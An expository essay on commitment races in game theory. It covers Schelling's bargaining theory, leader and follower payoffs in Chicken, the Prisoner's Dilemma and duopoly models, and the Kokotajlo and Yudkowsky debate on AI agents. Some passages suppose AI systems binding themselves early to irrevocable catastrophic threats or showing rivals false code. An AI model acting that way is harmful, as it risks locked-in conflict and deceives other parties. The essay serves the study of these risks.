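# Why commitments to threaten may start races and commitments to restraint may not

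## Commitments, threats, restraint and the argument about races

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a step a party takes to remove or penalise some of its own later options so that others will adjust to it. A government that writes its tariffs into law before trade talks begin makes a commitment, as does a firm that signs a contract with a heavy penalty for leaving it. A commitment can be a threat, as when a state binds itself to attack a neighbour that refuses a demand, or a restraint, as when it binds itself not to attack at all. One argument is that rivals have a reason to hurry into threats but no comparable reason to hurry into restraint, and that the rush to threaten becomes dangerous once software can carry out a threat that nobody can call off.

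### Gaining by giving up options

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain by making it impossible or too damaging to back down. By his own account in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, not from the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

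One of his examples is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who wants to pay $16,000, and the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale. But the seller knows the buyer can pay more, so the buyer's claim that $16,000 is his limit is not very credible. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so he would rather walk away. This leaves the seller to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

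The tactic fails if the seller never learns of the bet or if the buyer can get out of it. Schelling saw that the seller might find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. Betting with many people would make that harder. He found looser versions of the tactic in ordinary politics, such as when union officials stir up their members before wage talks until the officials can't accept less than they have asked for.

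The standard illustration today is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight at each other. Each most wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes how one driver can win by detaching the steering wheel and throwing it out of the car in full view. The other driver then has to swerve, because the first car cannot turn. In Schelling's own version, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop. Schelling used a phrase from accident law to describe the result, in which the committed driver has left the other the "last clear chance" to avoid the crash.

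*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a commitment device "soft" if it changes the cost of one's options, as betting the house does, and "hard" if it removes options, as throwing out the steering wheel does. Either kind of commitment has to be credible, which *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines as others believing that the party will do what it says it has bound itself to do.

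### Threats, promises and restraint

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) used the word "threat" more narrowly than in everyday speech, to mean saying that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the moment came. In his terms, a landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them, while a landowner who says he will shoot is making a threat. Once the other side has refused, carrying out a threat harms its maker and gains nothing, so the threat persuades only if its maker seems to have no choice but to carry it out.

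A threat commitment binds its maker to harm another party unless that party complies with a demand. The demand may be to hand something over or only to leave something alone, so extortion and nuclear deterrence both count. Such commitments are attractive largely because the maker never has to carry out the threat if the other party complies.

For Schelling, a promise, unlike a threat, binds its maker to the other party in the bargain, who can hold him to it or release him. He gives the example of a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner and a prisoner who would gladly keep quiet afterwards, but neither can find a way for the prisoner to bind himself to silence. Threats often need an accompanying promise too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays, works better if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring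 the files on payment. Otherwise the victim has little reason to pay.

A restraint commitment is a binding promise not to take a harmful or exploitative action, either unconditionally or as long as others also refrain. Schelling gave an early example involving states, in which a nation close to acquiring an irresistible weapon of surprise attack might want to renounce it, if it could find a way, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike first while it still could.

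*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers much the same problem with advanced AI in place of the weapon. Rivals of the United States might come to believe that it will soon have AI powerful enough to threaten their survival, and they might go to war to prevent that. The United States could lower the risk by binding itself not to use such AI against their survival. Patell and Guest examine ways to make breaking that commitment more damaging to the United States, such as public pledges that put its reputation at stake. They also examine "foreclosure guarantees", which are steps that would make the harmful act very difficult or impossible. A pledge of reputation is a soft commitment device, while a foreclosure guarantee is close to a hard one. Schelling gave an example of foreclosure in which two countries that want to agree not to make military use of an island may have to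 make the island useless.

### Conditional and unconditional commitments

An unconditional commitment binds its maker to an action regardless of what anyone else does. For example, state A could permanently scrap all its missiles within range of state B, no matter what B deploys. A conditional commitment makes the action depend on what the other party does or has committed to. For example, A could bind itself to keep its missiles out of range of B as long as B keeps its own out of range of A.

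Threats are nearly always conditional. Schelling wrote that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction. The distinction is less clear in the game of Chicken. A driver without a steering wheel has committed unconditionally to going straight, but going straight hurts only an opponent who fails to swerve, so the commitment affects the opponent as a threat would.

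Whether a commitment to restraint achieves anything can depend on whether it is conditional, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* uses the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why. In this game, two parties would both be better off if both cooperated than if both defected, yet each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If one party commits unconditionally to cooperate, the other still does better by defecting, and presumably will. Suppose instead that the first party commits to cooperate if and only if the other does. Then either both cooperate or both defect, and the other party prefers that both cooperate.

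Conditional commitments are usually harder to construct, because the maker has to bind itself to a whole pattern of responses rather than one act. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes commitments that depend on the other party's commitment, which may itself depend on the first party's, potentially without end. According to the same paper, unconditional commitments can lead to better results for everyone when giving up some threats brings others to cooperate.

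### Commitments that machines carry out

Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations had no simple, universal way of binding themselves. Most of the devices in his essay are improvised and somewhat unreliable, such as reputations, side bets and messengers whose orders nobody can change in time. A few are mechanical, such as the time lock on a bank vault, which protects the staff because a robber gains nothing by threatening people who cannot open it.

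An automated commitment is one that software or an AI agent carries out and that its owner cannot, or cannot easily, stop. An AI agent is a program that pursues a task through many steps with little supervision. The usual example is Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack had incapacitated its leaders. An enemy could then not expect to escape retaliation by killing the people who would order it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the mechanism as automatic and largely irrevocable, with little chance to override it or de-escalate once it is triggered.

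An owner may want no override. If a human can still call off a threat, the other side may reasonably doubt it, so anyone who wants others to believe the threat has an incentive to hand the decision to a machine. Software can also handle more complicated conditions than a time lock. One existing example is the smart contract, a program that carries out the terms of an agreement by itself.

It is uncertain how well AI systems will be able to bind themselves in ways that others can verify. Early writing on AI safety often assumed that such systems could inspect each other's source code. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that this fits AI as developers now build it, because systems produced by large-scale training may be about as opaque to one another as human brains are. The purpose of a commitment is to get others to adjust, but one they cannot verify gives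 them no reason to do so, even though it may still bind its maker.

### Commitment races

Schelling's essay already contained the possibility of a race. He imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer final, and in which buyer and seller know each other's true limits. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" gets the house at that price unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart", so the only skill in bargaining is speaking first.

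Schelling then made the two parties bargain by letter. A pledge now binds once signed, but the other side learns of it only when the post arrives. Both may sign before either letter gets through. Their commitments are then incompatible, meaning that they cannot both be honoured without conflict, and the sale falls through although both parties wanted it.

A commitment race is a situation in which each party gains by committing before the other, so all commit sooner than they would jointly choose. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described the problem in a 2019 essay, *The Commitment Races problem*. Its central claim is that agents that choose entirely by expected consequences will both make threats and give in to them, so each has a motive to bind itself before it has learned or thought as much as it should. Kokotajlo described his claims as strong but weakly held, and in September 2020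 he added a note calling the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* raises a similar worry about nearer-term systems, describing a possible "arms race" in the commitments that AI assistants make and are able to execute.

### The argument in five premises

Most of the reasoning about threats comes from Kokotajlo's essay, but the contrast with restraint and the conclusion about automated commitment go beyond the essay.

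1. An early threat pays its maker. A party that binds itself to a threat before its rival has acted does better than it would have done without one, because the rival sees that the threat is binding and finds it cheaper to give in.

2. Committing first pays more than committing second. This does not follow from the claim that threats pay, since a threat might pay its maker just as well whoever moved first. The premise is that each party would rather make the commitment to which the other has to respond, as the buyer and seller would in the "cross my heart" society.

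3. Rivals therefore hurry, and hurry produces clashing or ill-judged commitments. Parties that bind themselves in ignorance of each other may find that their demands are incompatible, and a party that binds itself too soon may be stuck with a policy it would have rejected after more thought. *The Commitment Races problem* offers a case with both faults: two AI systems each resolve, early on, to punish bullying heavily, with slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. They meet many years later and end up locked into all-out war.

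4. Restraint gives no such gain to whoever is first. A party that binds itself unconditionally not to strike makes its rival safer and gets nothing in exchange. If it binds itself only for as long as the rival does the same, both may benefit, but the one that moved first gets no larger share. Nobody loses by letting the other side go ahead.

5. The danger of automated commitment therefore lies in the race to threaten. Machines that carry out binding threats are dangerous, on this view, mainly because they let rivals commit faster and more firmly than people can, so that removing the advantage of going first would remove most of the danger. To reject this premise is to hold that a machine nobody can stop, acting on a false alarm, would do much the same harm if its owner had built it at leisure and with no rival in sight.

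## Comparing the payoffs of going first and going second

Whether a party gains from committing is a separate question from whether it gains from committing first. To distinguish them, we can compare three payoffs for each party. L is the party's payoff as leader, when it commits and the other side sees this and makes its best reply. F is its payoff as follower, when the other side has committed first. S is its payoff when nobody commits and both choose at the same time.

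A party wants to commit at all if L exceeds S. It races if L exceeds F, waits if F exceeds L, and does not mind the order if they are equal. L and F depend on the commitment, so a state's L for a threat to attack can be quite different from its L for a promise not to attack.

S depends on what the parties do when they cannot see each other's choices. Analysts usually assume that they reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither party would gain by changing only its own choice. When a game has several equilibria, S depends on which one the parties expect.

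Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann (2010), in *Endogenous timing game with non-monotonic reaction functions*, use almost the same test. They define a first-mover advantage as L exceeding F and a first-mover incentive as L exceeding S. They also compare F and S, which matters when the parties can choose when to move.

### Chicken

In the table below, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
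|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A goes straight** | 5, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A commits to going straight, B gets 1 by swerving and −10 by going straight, so B swerves and A gets 5. The game is symmetric, so either driver gets 5 by going first (L) and 1 by going second (F).

Without commitments, there are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight, but identical drivers have no way to tell who should do which. In the symmetric equilibrium, which is mixed, each driver chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between swerving and going straight. If B swerves with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p + 1(1 − p) from swerving and 5p − 10(1 − p) from going straight. These are equal when p is 11/13, or about 85%. Each driver's expected payoff is then about 2.7, and they crash about 2.4% of the time.

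So L is 5, S is about 2.7 and F is 1. Each driver wants to commit before the other does.

In the same game, a driver who commits to restraint by swerving gets 1, which is worse than not committing, and the other driver gets 5. If his car could react to the other car, he could instead commit to swerve if and only if the other driver does. The other driver would then be choosing between 3 and −10, so both would swerve and get 3, whichever of them made the commitment. That is slightly better than the 2.7 each can expect without commitments. But a driver who can bind himself to this can presumably also bind himself to going straight, which would get him 5.

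### The Prisoner's Dilemma

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without commitments, both defect, so S is 1. If A commits unconditionally to cooperate, B still defects, so L is 0 and F is 5. Since L is below S, neither party will make the commitment, though each would like the other to.

Committing to defect changes nothing, because the other party would defect anyway. In *Endogenous Timing of Moves in 2x2 Games*, McAdams proves more generally that the order of moves doesn't affect the result if both players have an action that is best whatever the other does.

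If A commits to cooperate only if B does, both cooperate, and L and F are both 3. Both payoffs are well above S, so each party has good reason to want the commitment made, but neither has any reason to make it first. If making it is a burden, for example because it requires letting inspectors in, L falls a little below F and each party would rather the other made the commitment. The equality of L and F also depends on full cooperation for full cooperation being the only deal available, since a leader who could offer less might try to bargain over the terms of restraint.

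### The Stag Hunt

Two hunters can catch a stag only if they hunt it together, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A commits to hunting the stag, B gets 4 by joining and 3 by hunting a hare, so B joins. The payoff of going first, L, and the payoff of going second, F, are both 4.

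Without commitments, the hunters are in equilibrium if both hunt stag or both hunt hare. A hunter will go for the stag only if he is at least 75% sure that the other will too. Otherwise the certain 3 is worth more than a chance of 4. S is 4 if the hunters trust each other and 3 if they don't. A commitment to hunt stag reassures the other hunter, which helps when trust is low. Either hunter can make the commitment, and the one who does gives up nothing.

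### How the follower responds

Chicken and the Stag Hunt differ in how one side's commitment changes the other's best reply. In Chicken, the surer a driver is that the other will go straight, the more he wants to swerve. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes, because when one party does more of something, the other's best reply is to do less. In the Stag Hunt, one party's commitment to hunt stag makes the other want to hunt stag too. Such actions are strategic complements, because when one party does more, the other's best reply is to do more as well.

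Most of the theory comes from the study of duopoly, a market with two sellers. If the sellers choose how much to produce, their quantities are usually strategic substitutes, because when one produces more, the price falls and the other does better by producing less. If they choose prices for similar but not identical products, the prices are usually strategic complements, because a seller can charge more when its rival does.

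In 1985 the economist Esther Gal-Or showed that, between two identical players, the leader does better than the follower if the follower's best response is to do less when the leader does more (strategic substitutes). The follower does better if its best response is to do more (strategic complements). Dowrick (1986), in *von Stackelberg and Cournot Duopoly*, found that with substitutes each firm wants to lead, and with complements each wants the other to lead, provided that their profits depend on the choices in similar ways.

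A price leader earns less than its follower, even though it could have chosen the price it would charge without leading. *Endogenous price leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 2004) gives a short proof for identical firms. The leader sets a higher price than it would in simultaneous play because it can count on the follower to raise its own price in response, though by less. If the follower matched the leader's price, both would earn the same profit. Since it chooses to undercut instead, it must earn more that way, and the undercutting takes sales from the leader.

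The differences can be small. Suppose two firms have no costs, and the number of units each sells is 100 minus its own price in dollars plus half its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each would charge about $66.67 and earn $4,444 (S). If one set its price first, it would charge $71.43 and earn $4,464 (L), and the follower would charge $67.86 and earn $4,605 (F). So F exceeds L, and L exceeds S.

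The leader's high price is a form of unconditional restraint because it amounts to a promise not to undercut. Unlike unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, it leaves the party that commits better off than if nobody had committed, but it leaves the other party even better off. A commitment to unconditional restraint can therefore be worth making without starting a race.

Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, found that in a broad class of symmetric games, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. These games have a single symmetric equilibrium, and a player who always makes its best reply either always gains or always loses as the other player's choice rises. So whenever the leader gets more than the follower in these games, the follower is worse off than if neither player had been able to commit.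 The 2003 version of the paper suggests that in these games either both players want to move first or both want to move second. The Stag Hunt can have L equal to F because it has more than one symmetric equilibrium.

### When parties choose their own timing

The discussion so far has assumed that one party goes first. In 1934 the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, after whom the leader-follower model is named, objected that two firms will often want the same role, which leaves no stable way to assign it. If both want to lead, the result could be a fight that Van Damme and Hurkens call a "Stackelberg war".

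In *Endogenous timing in duopoly games*, Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) let the players choose when to move. In one of their models, each player decides to move early or late, and both announce their decisions before acting. They play simultaneously if they pick the same time; otherwise, the early player leads.

Fonseca, Müller and Normann (2005), in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, give a numerical version in which two firms choose quantities. The price is 30 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 6 to make. In simultaneous play each firm produces 8 units and earns 64. A leader would produce 12 and earn 72, while its follower would cut back to 6 and earn 36. The choice of timing then has these payoffs:

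| | B moves early | B moves late |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves early** | 64, 64 | 72, 36 |
| **A moves late** | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

In this model, each firm earns more by moving early, whatever the other does. If its rival moves late, a firm earns 72 by moving early instead of 64. If its rival moves early, it earns 64 instead of 36. Both firms therefore race to move early, but neither ends up leading, and each earns 64, the same as if neither could commit.

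Chicken has the same pattern, with a payoff of 5 for leading, 1 for following and about 2.7 for simultaneous play. Both drivers therefore choose to move early, and each expects about 2.7. But the model makes moving early fairly safe, because a driver who has chosen to do so can still swerve and knows whether the other is moving early too.

In Hamilton and Slutsky's other, stricter model, a player can move early only by fixing its choice without knowing whether the other is doing the same. A player who waits sees any early choice and can respond. This is closer to Schelling's bargaining by letter, where each party may sign a pledge before it learns that the other has signed one. Fonseca and colleagues note that in the quantity game this model has equilibria with one leader and one follower. It also has an equilibrium in which both firms commit early, but the strategy they use there never does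 better than waiting and sometimes does worse.

In Chicken, if the drivers know who will commit, one goes straight, the other swerves and nobody crashes. If they don't know, then in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each commits to going straight with probability c and otherwise waits. A driver who commits expects 5 − 15c, because he crashes if the other has also committed. A driver who waits gets 1 if the other has committed and about 2.7 if not. Committing and waiting have the same expected payoff when c is about 17%. Although each driver would gladly commit if he knew the other would wait, being able to commit makes both worse off with these payoffs. Each expects about 2.4, compared with 2.7 if neither could commit, and the chance of a crash rises from 2.4% to about 4.6%.

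When following is better than leading, players move one after the other. Two firms setting prices would each prefer to follow, but if both wait, they set prices simultaneously, which is worse for both than leading or following. Van Damme and Hurkens asked which firm would lead when one has lower costs. They used risk dominance, which selects the equilibrium that is less risky for players who are unsure what the other will do. The high-cost firm gains more from following and can wait longer, so the low-cost firm leads.

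This kind of waiting game ends because L is greater than S. With unconditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, L is less than S, so each party can wait forever without regretting it.

The order of moves depends on more than whether actions are substitutes or complements. Amir (1995), in *Endogenous Timing in Two-Player Games*, used a counterexample to show that predicting the order also requires each player's payoff to move in one direction as the other's action increases. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann sort games by both features. In their analysis, a leader emerges only if at least one party prefers following to moving simultaneously (F exceeds S). If F is below S for both parties, both move early.

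One of their examples is military spending by hostile countries, where each country's spending harms the other and leads it to spend more. The country that goes first spends less than it would if both chose simultaneously, because it expects its rival to cut back in turn, and both end up better off. Like the price leader, it commits early to restraint. This result assumes that each country responds to its rival's cuts by cutting its own spending. The result would reverse if a country saw those cuts as an opportunity to get ahead.

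Unequal parties may not race even when one of them is eager to lead. Rota-Graziosi and Hoffmann discuss contests, such as lobbying for the same favour, in which one party, the favourite, has a better than even chance of winning. The favourite tries harder when the underdog does, but the underdog eases off when the favourite tries harder. According to their theorem, the underdog goes first and commits to a modest effort. The favourite then relaxes, and both do better than if they had chosen at the same time.

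A party may also hurry to commit when it has nothing to gain from its own commitment. In an example from McAdams, the US Department of Energy and the defence research agency DARPA each choose to fund either batteries or solar power. The department prefers to fund batteries whatever DARPA does, but it most wants DARPA to fund solar. DARPA wants to fund the same thing as the department, preferably batteries. If they choose at the same time, both fund batteries, which is DARPA's favourite result. The department could do better by committing to solar first, because DARPA would then fund solar too.

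DARPA can prevent this by asking Congress for its money now rather than next year. Its L is no higher than its S, so it would be content if nobody could commit. It moves early only because its F is lower. A state racing to commit before its rival could likewise be trying to avoid having to respond to the rival's commitment, and an observer might find it hard to tell whether the state was doing that or trying to gain something.

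### Games that commitments cannot change

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023), in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, study commitments that are irrevocable and can depend on what others have committed to, as a smart contract can. They use the example of the letter in which a new British prime minister tells submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Suppose an enemy can read the letter and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letter calls for retaliation. The prime minister can no longer deter the enemy by ordering retaliation, because that order would trigger the attack. Whoever commits first in this way can threaten to punish the other side's commitments as well as its later actions.

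They call a game "Stackelberg resilient" if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. The game in which one player threatens nuclear annihilation over a coin is not resilient. A game is trivially resilient if its equilibrium is already every player's favourite outcome, because no leader could gain by forcing a different one.

The Stag Hunt passes the formal test if the hunters move one after the other. The first goes for the stag, the second joins, and both get their highest possible payoff. The simultaneous version fails, even though neither hunter has a reason to race, because the definition compares all the equilibria. Both hunting hare is an equilibrium without commitments, but it disappears once a hunter can commit to the stag.

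The Prisoner's Dilemma is not resilient either. When both parties can make commitments that depend on each other's, they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, whoever commits first. Resilience is therefore a stricter condition than the absence of a race, since it excludes games where commitments help everyone as well as games where they help only the leader.

Small details of a game can decide whether one player can harm another by committing first. Landis and Schwartzbach compare two published designs for escrow, an arrangement that holds a buyer's payment until the goods arrive. In one, buyer and seller both put down deposits, and a program checks any disputed digital item against a fingerprint that the seller published beforehand. A seller who commits first can refuse to send the item unless the buyer commits to disputing a correct delivery, and the buyer then loses the deposit.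 The buyer will still agree if the item is worth more than the price and the deposit together. The seller earns nothing extra, so the attack assumes a seller who will harm the buyer when doing so leaves the seller no worse off. If the buyer commits first, the trade goes through as intended.

The other design sends disputes to an outside judge who sometimes makes mistakes. A false dispute might cost the seller money, so the seller has no reason to provoke one, which makes the design resilient. Landis and Schwartzbach show that a computer can efficiently check whether a design is resilient when there are two parties who see each other's moves, but that the problem is intractable in general.

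## When an early threat pays, and when it does not

The argument about races begins with two premises. The first is that an early threat benefits whoever makes it, which requires the payoff L to exceed S. The second is that committing first is better than committing second, which requires L to exceed F. Both hold in Chicken, but there we assume that the second driver sees that the steering wheel is gone, that nobody can put it back, and that the second driver will then swerve.

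### Bullies and cowards

*The Commitment Races problem* derives both premises from one assumption about how agents choose. Kokotajlo calls an agent a "consequentialist" if it chooses actions only by their expected consequences and doesn't care how its options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in without retaliating, so he calls it a bully. It will also give in to a credible threat whenever refusing would be worse, even if the other side created the danger on purpose, so he calls it a coward. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely control the other.

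For Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on what it has learned about the other agent by the time it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that commits on Tuesday without knowing about its rival's commitment on Monday has not given way to it. An agent can therefore gain by committing before it has learned much about its rival, but it also has reason to learn more before doing anything drastic. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Both do better if the game goes on for a while, but each wants to end it just before the other does.

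The argument works only if agents give in to threats as well as make them. An agent gains nothing from committing early to a threat if the other side won't give in.

### Threateners and targets

In some races, such as Chicken, each rival wants to threaten the other. In others, one party wants to make a threat and the target only wants to be left alone. The target can win this second kind of race by being the first to commit to not giving in.

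Landis and Schwartzbach describe a simple game of the latter kind. B has a coin and can give it to A or keep it. A can then trigger a nuclear annihilation that is infinitely bad for both. Otherwise, whoever has the coin gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Suppose neither A nor B can commit. If B keeps the coin, A can accept 0 or destroy everything, so A does nothing. B foresees this and keeps the coin. Now suppose A can bind itself beforehand to trigger the annihilation unless it gets the coin. B must then choose between losing the coin and losing everything, so it hands over the coin, and A never has to carry out the threat.

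B can prevent this by first committing to keep the coin whatever happens. If A sees that commitment, it has no reason to make the threat, because the threat could no longer get A the coin and would destroy them both. But if B makes the same commitment after A has made the threat, annihilation is certain.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody commits** | 0 | 1 |
| **A commits first** | 1 | 0 |
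| **B commits first** | 0 | 1 |

Both parties would rather commit first than second, since L is 1 and F is 0 for each. However, only A gains from commitments being possible. B's S is already 1, so B hurries only to avoid having to respond to A, much as DARPA did in the funding example. The premise that an early threat is beneficial is true for A, provided that B has not already committed.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Two people share an island, and each can see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats, and enslaves the other by threatening him with a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming a "threat-ignorer", since there is no point in threatening someone who will visibly ignore it. This works even though he acts second, but only because the bomb's owner had not thought to bind himself against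 that move. Later the owner absent-mindedly threatens him again over a coconut, the slave refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

A third party can sometimes protect the target, but it too has to commit in time. In another of Landis and Schwartzbach's examples, A threatens to leave the outcome to C unless B does what A wants. B has reason to give in because C would choose the outcome that is worst for B. If C has already committed to choosing a milder outcome whenever A makes this threat, B can safely refuse, and A does better not to threaten. If C commits last, it can't help B, because its commitment is then the same as its actual choice, and C prefers the outcome that is worse for B.

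### Whether the other side sees the commitment

Schelling held that a commitment must be irreversible and its maker must communicate it reliably. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that even a slight chance of error in communication could eliminate the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, used a game similar to Bagwell's example. The game represents two firms choosing how much to produce, but we can describe the leader as acting boldly or modestly and the follower as yielding or standing firm. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

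| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader is bold** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader is modest** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower is better off yielding to a bold leader and standing firm against a modest one. If the follower sees exactly what the leader has done, the leader acts boldly, the follower yields, and the leader earns 4.80. If they choose at the same time, the leader is better off being modest whatever the follower does, so the follower stands firm and the leader earns 3.20.

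Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader has been bold, it will dismiss any report of modesty as a mistake and yield anyway. But then the leader could earn 6.40 by being modest, so the follower can't reasonably be certain. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where nobody chooses at random, is the one the players would reach if the follower saw nothing.

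Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on leaving out mixed strategies. With a 1% error rate, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader is bold 99% of the time. The follower always yields after a report of boldness, and yields about half the time after a report of modesty. Because the leader is occasionally modest, the follower has a reason to take the reports seriously. The leader expects to earn about 4.78, almost as much as if the follower could see its move perfectly. Even with a 10% error rate, it would expect 4.60.

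Van Damme and Hurkens also offered a theory of why players would select this equilibrium, and Huck and Müller's participants mostly ended up near it after some practice. In *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) studied games with more players and found that, barring special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome of the game without noise nearly survives when the noise is small. A little noise is therefore a weak reason to expect no race.

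Noise also affects threats differently from the commitment in Bagwell's example. His result depends on the leader wanting the follower to believe in a commitment that the leader has not made. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who knows that the other will swerve does best by really going straight, so the outcome in which the first driver goes straight and the second swerves survives noise. But so does the opposite outcome, in which the second driver goes straight regardless and treats any sign of a missing steering wheel as a mistake. If the second driver could see perfectly that the wheel was gone, going straight would make no sense, because it would mean a certain crash.

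In the coin game, A has no motive to fake its commitment if committing is free. But if A has to build an expensive doomsday machine to commit, it would rather convince B that the machine exists without building it. B knows this, so B has reason to doubt that the machine exists even if A has built it.

Having to give something up to observe a commitment can matter as much as observing it inaccurately. Morgan and Várdy (2013) found in *The Fragility of Commitment* that in many standard games, if the follower must give up a small part of its payoff to observe the leader's choice, the payoffs are the same as if it could not observe the choice. This is because a follower that expects a commitment has no reason to check, which leaves the leader no reason to commit. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, for example if they usually choose the better option but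 sometimes make mistakes.

The value of an early threat also depends on what the follower can pay to learn. *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (Morgan and Vardy, 2007) studies contests, where each side spends effort to win a prize. It finds that the value of commitment disappears if the follower has to pay to see the leader's effort, but survives if the follower pays to see how effective that effort was. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024), the follower chooses how precise a signal to buy, and there is an equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment.

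A target may also refuse to look at a threat. In Chicken, a driver has no reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver is blindfolded and won't see it. When a reader of his essay suggested this, Kokotajlo answered that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, since the driver binds himself to act on what he already believes. If both drivers wear blindfolds, they may still crash.

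The obvious way for an AI system to show a commitment is to let the other side read its code. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, points out that the other side also has to verify that this code governs the system's behaviour. A system that would gain from deceiving the other side might be able to show it different code.

### How binding a threat has to be

Landis and Schwartzbach treat annihilation as infinitely bad, so any chance of it would make B hand over the coin. It is more realistic to give both parties a payoff of −100 if it happens. If B keeps the coin and A carries out the threat with probability q, B's expected payoff is (1 − q) − 100q, or 1 − 101q. Handing over the coin gives B 0, which is better if q is more than about 1%.

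A therefore doesn't need a fully irrevocable commitment. It could use a device with only a 2% chance of triggering the annihilation if B refuses, as long as B believes in the device and A can't switch it off. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

The calculation is less favorable to threats from A's side. Suppose B will refuse anyway with probability r, perhaps because it has misunderstood or has already bound itself to refuse. If A has made annihilation certain after a refusal, it expects (1 − r) − 100r, which is better than making no threat only if r is below about 1%. With the 2% device, A loses an average of 2 after a refusal, so the threat is worth making if r is below a third.

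So an irrevocable threat of catastrophe is worth making only if the agent making it is almost sure that the target will give in. A less certain agent would do better to make a weaker threat, or none until it has learned more about the target. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be much more capable of making devastating commitments than people are, because they could alter their own code. That would make such threats easier to make, but misjudging the target would be no less harmful.

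### Targets that will not give in

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an agent that seems committed. He illustrates this with a version of the Ultimatum Game in which two parties divide $10 and get nothing if they fail to agree. Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. If the other party has bound itself to accept no less than $6, he would offer $6 with a probability slightly below 5/6, and otherwise let the deal fail. The other party would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so it would gain nothing by demanding more than its fair share, however early it committed.

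Under the same rule, he would accept a demand for $9 a little less than 5/9 of the time (about 56%). If other parties know the rule before they commit, they gain nothing by making an unfair demand, and the premise that early threats pay is false. But if someone demands $6 anyway, the rule gives Yudkowsky about $3.33 on average, compared with $4 if he always gave in, and leaves both sides with nothing about one time in six. That risk may be acceptable when they are dividing $10, but it would be serious if failure meant war.

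Kokotajlo agreed with much of this. He had defined consequentialists narrowly, and his definition excludes Yudkowsky's agent because it sometimes turns down an offer that is better than nothing. He thought that agents worth calling rational would probably handle such cases well, but he was less confident about the AI systems people will actually build. Under standard accounts of rationality, an agent should make its best reply to what others do. Developers might build in this rule, or a system might pick it up early from its surroundings. The system might already be caught in a race by the time it could adopt a wiser rule.

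He also argued that the incentive reverses if enough other agents resist exploitation. Threats would then waste resources and start fights, and might lead others to gang up on the threatener. This fits the calculation for the coin game, where even a small chance of refusal made the most drastic threat unprofitable. Yudkowsky said he had been describing properties a solution would need, rather than a solution he could derive from first principles.

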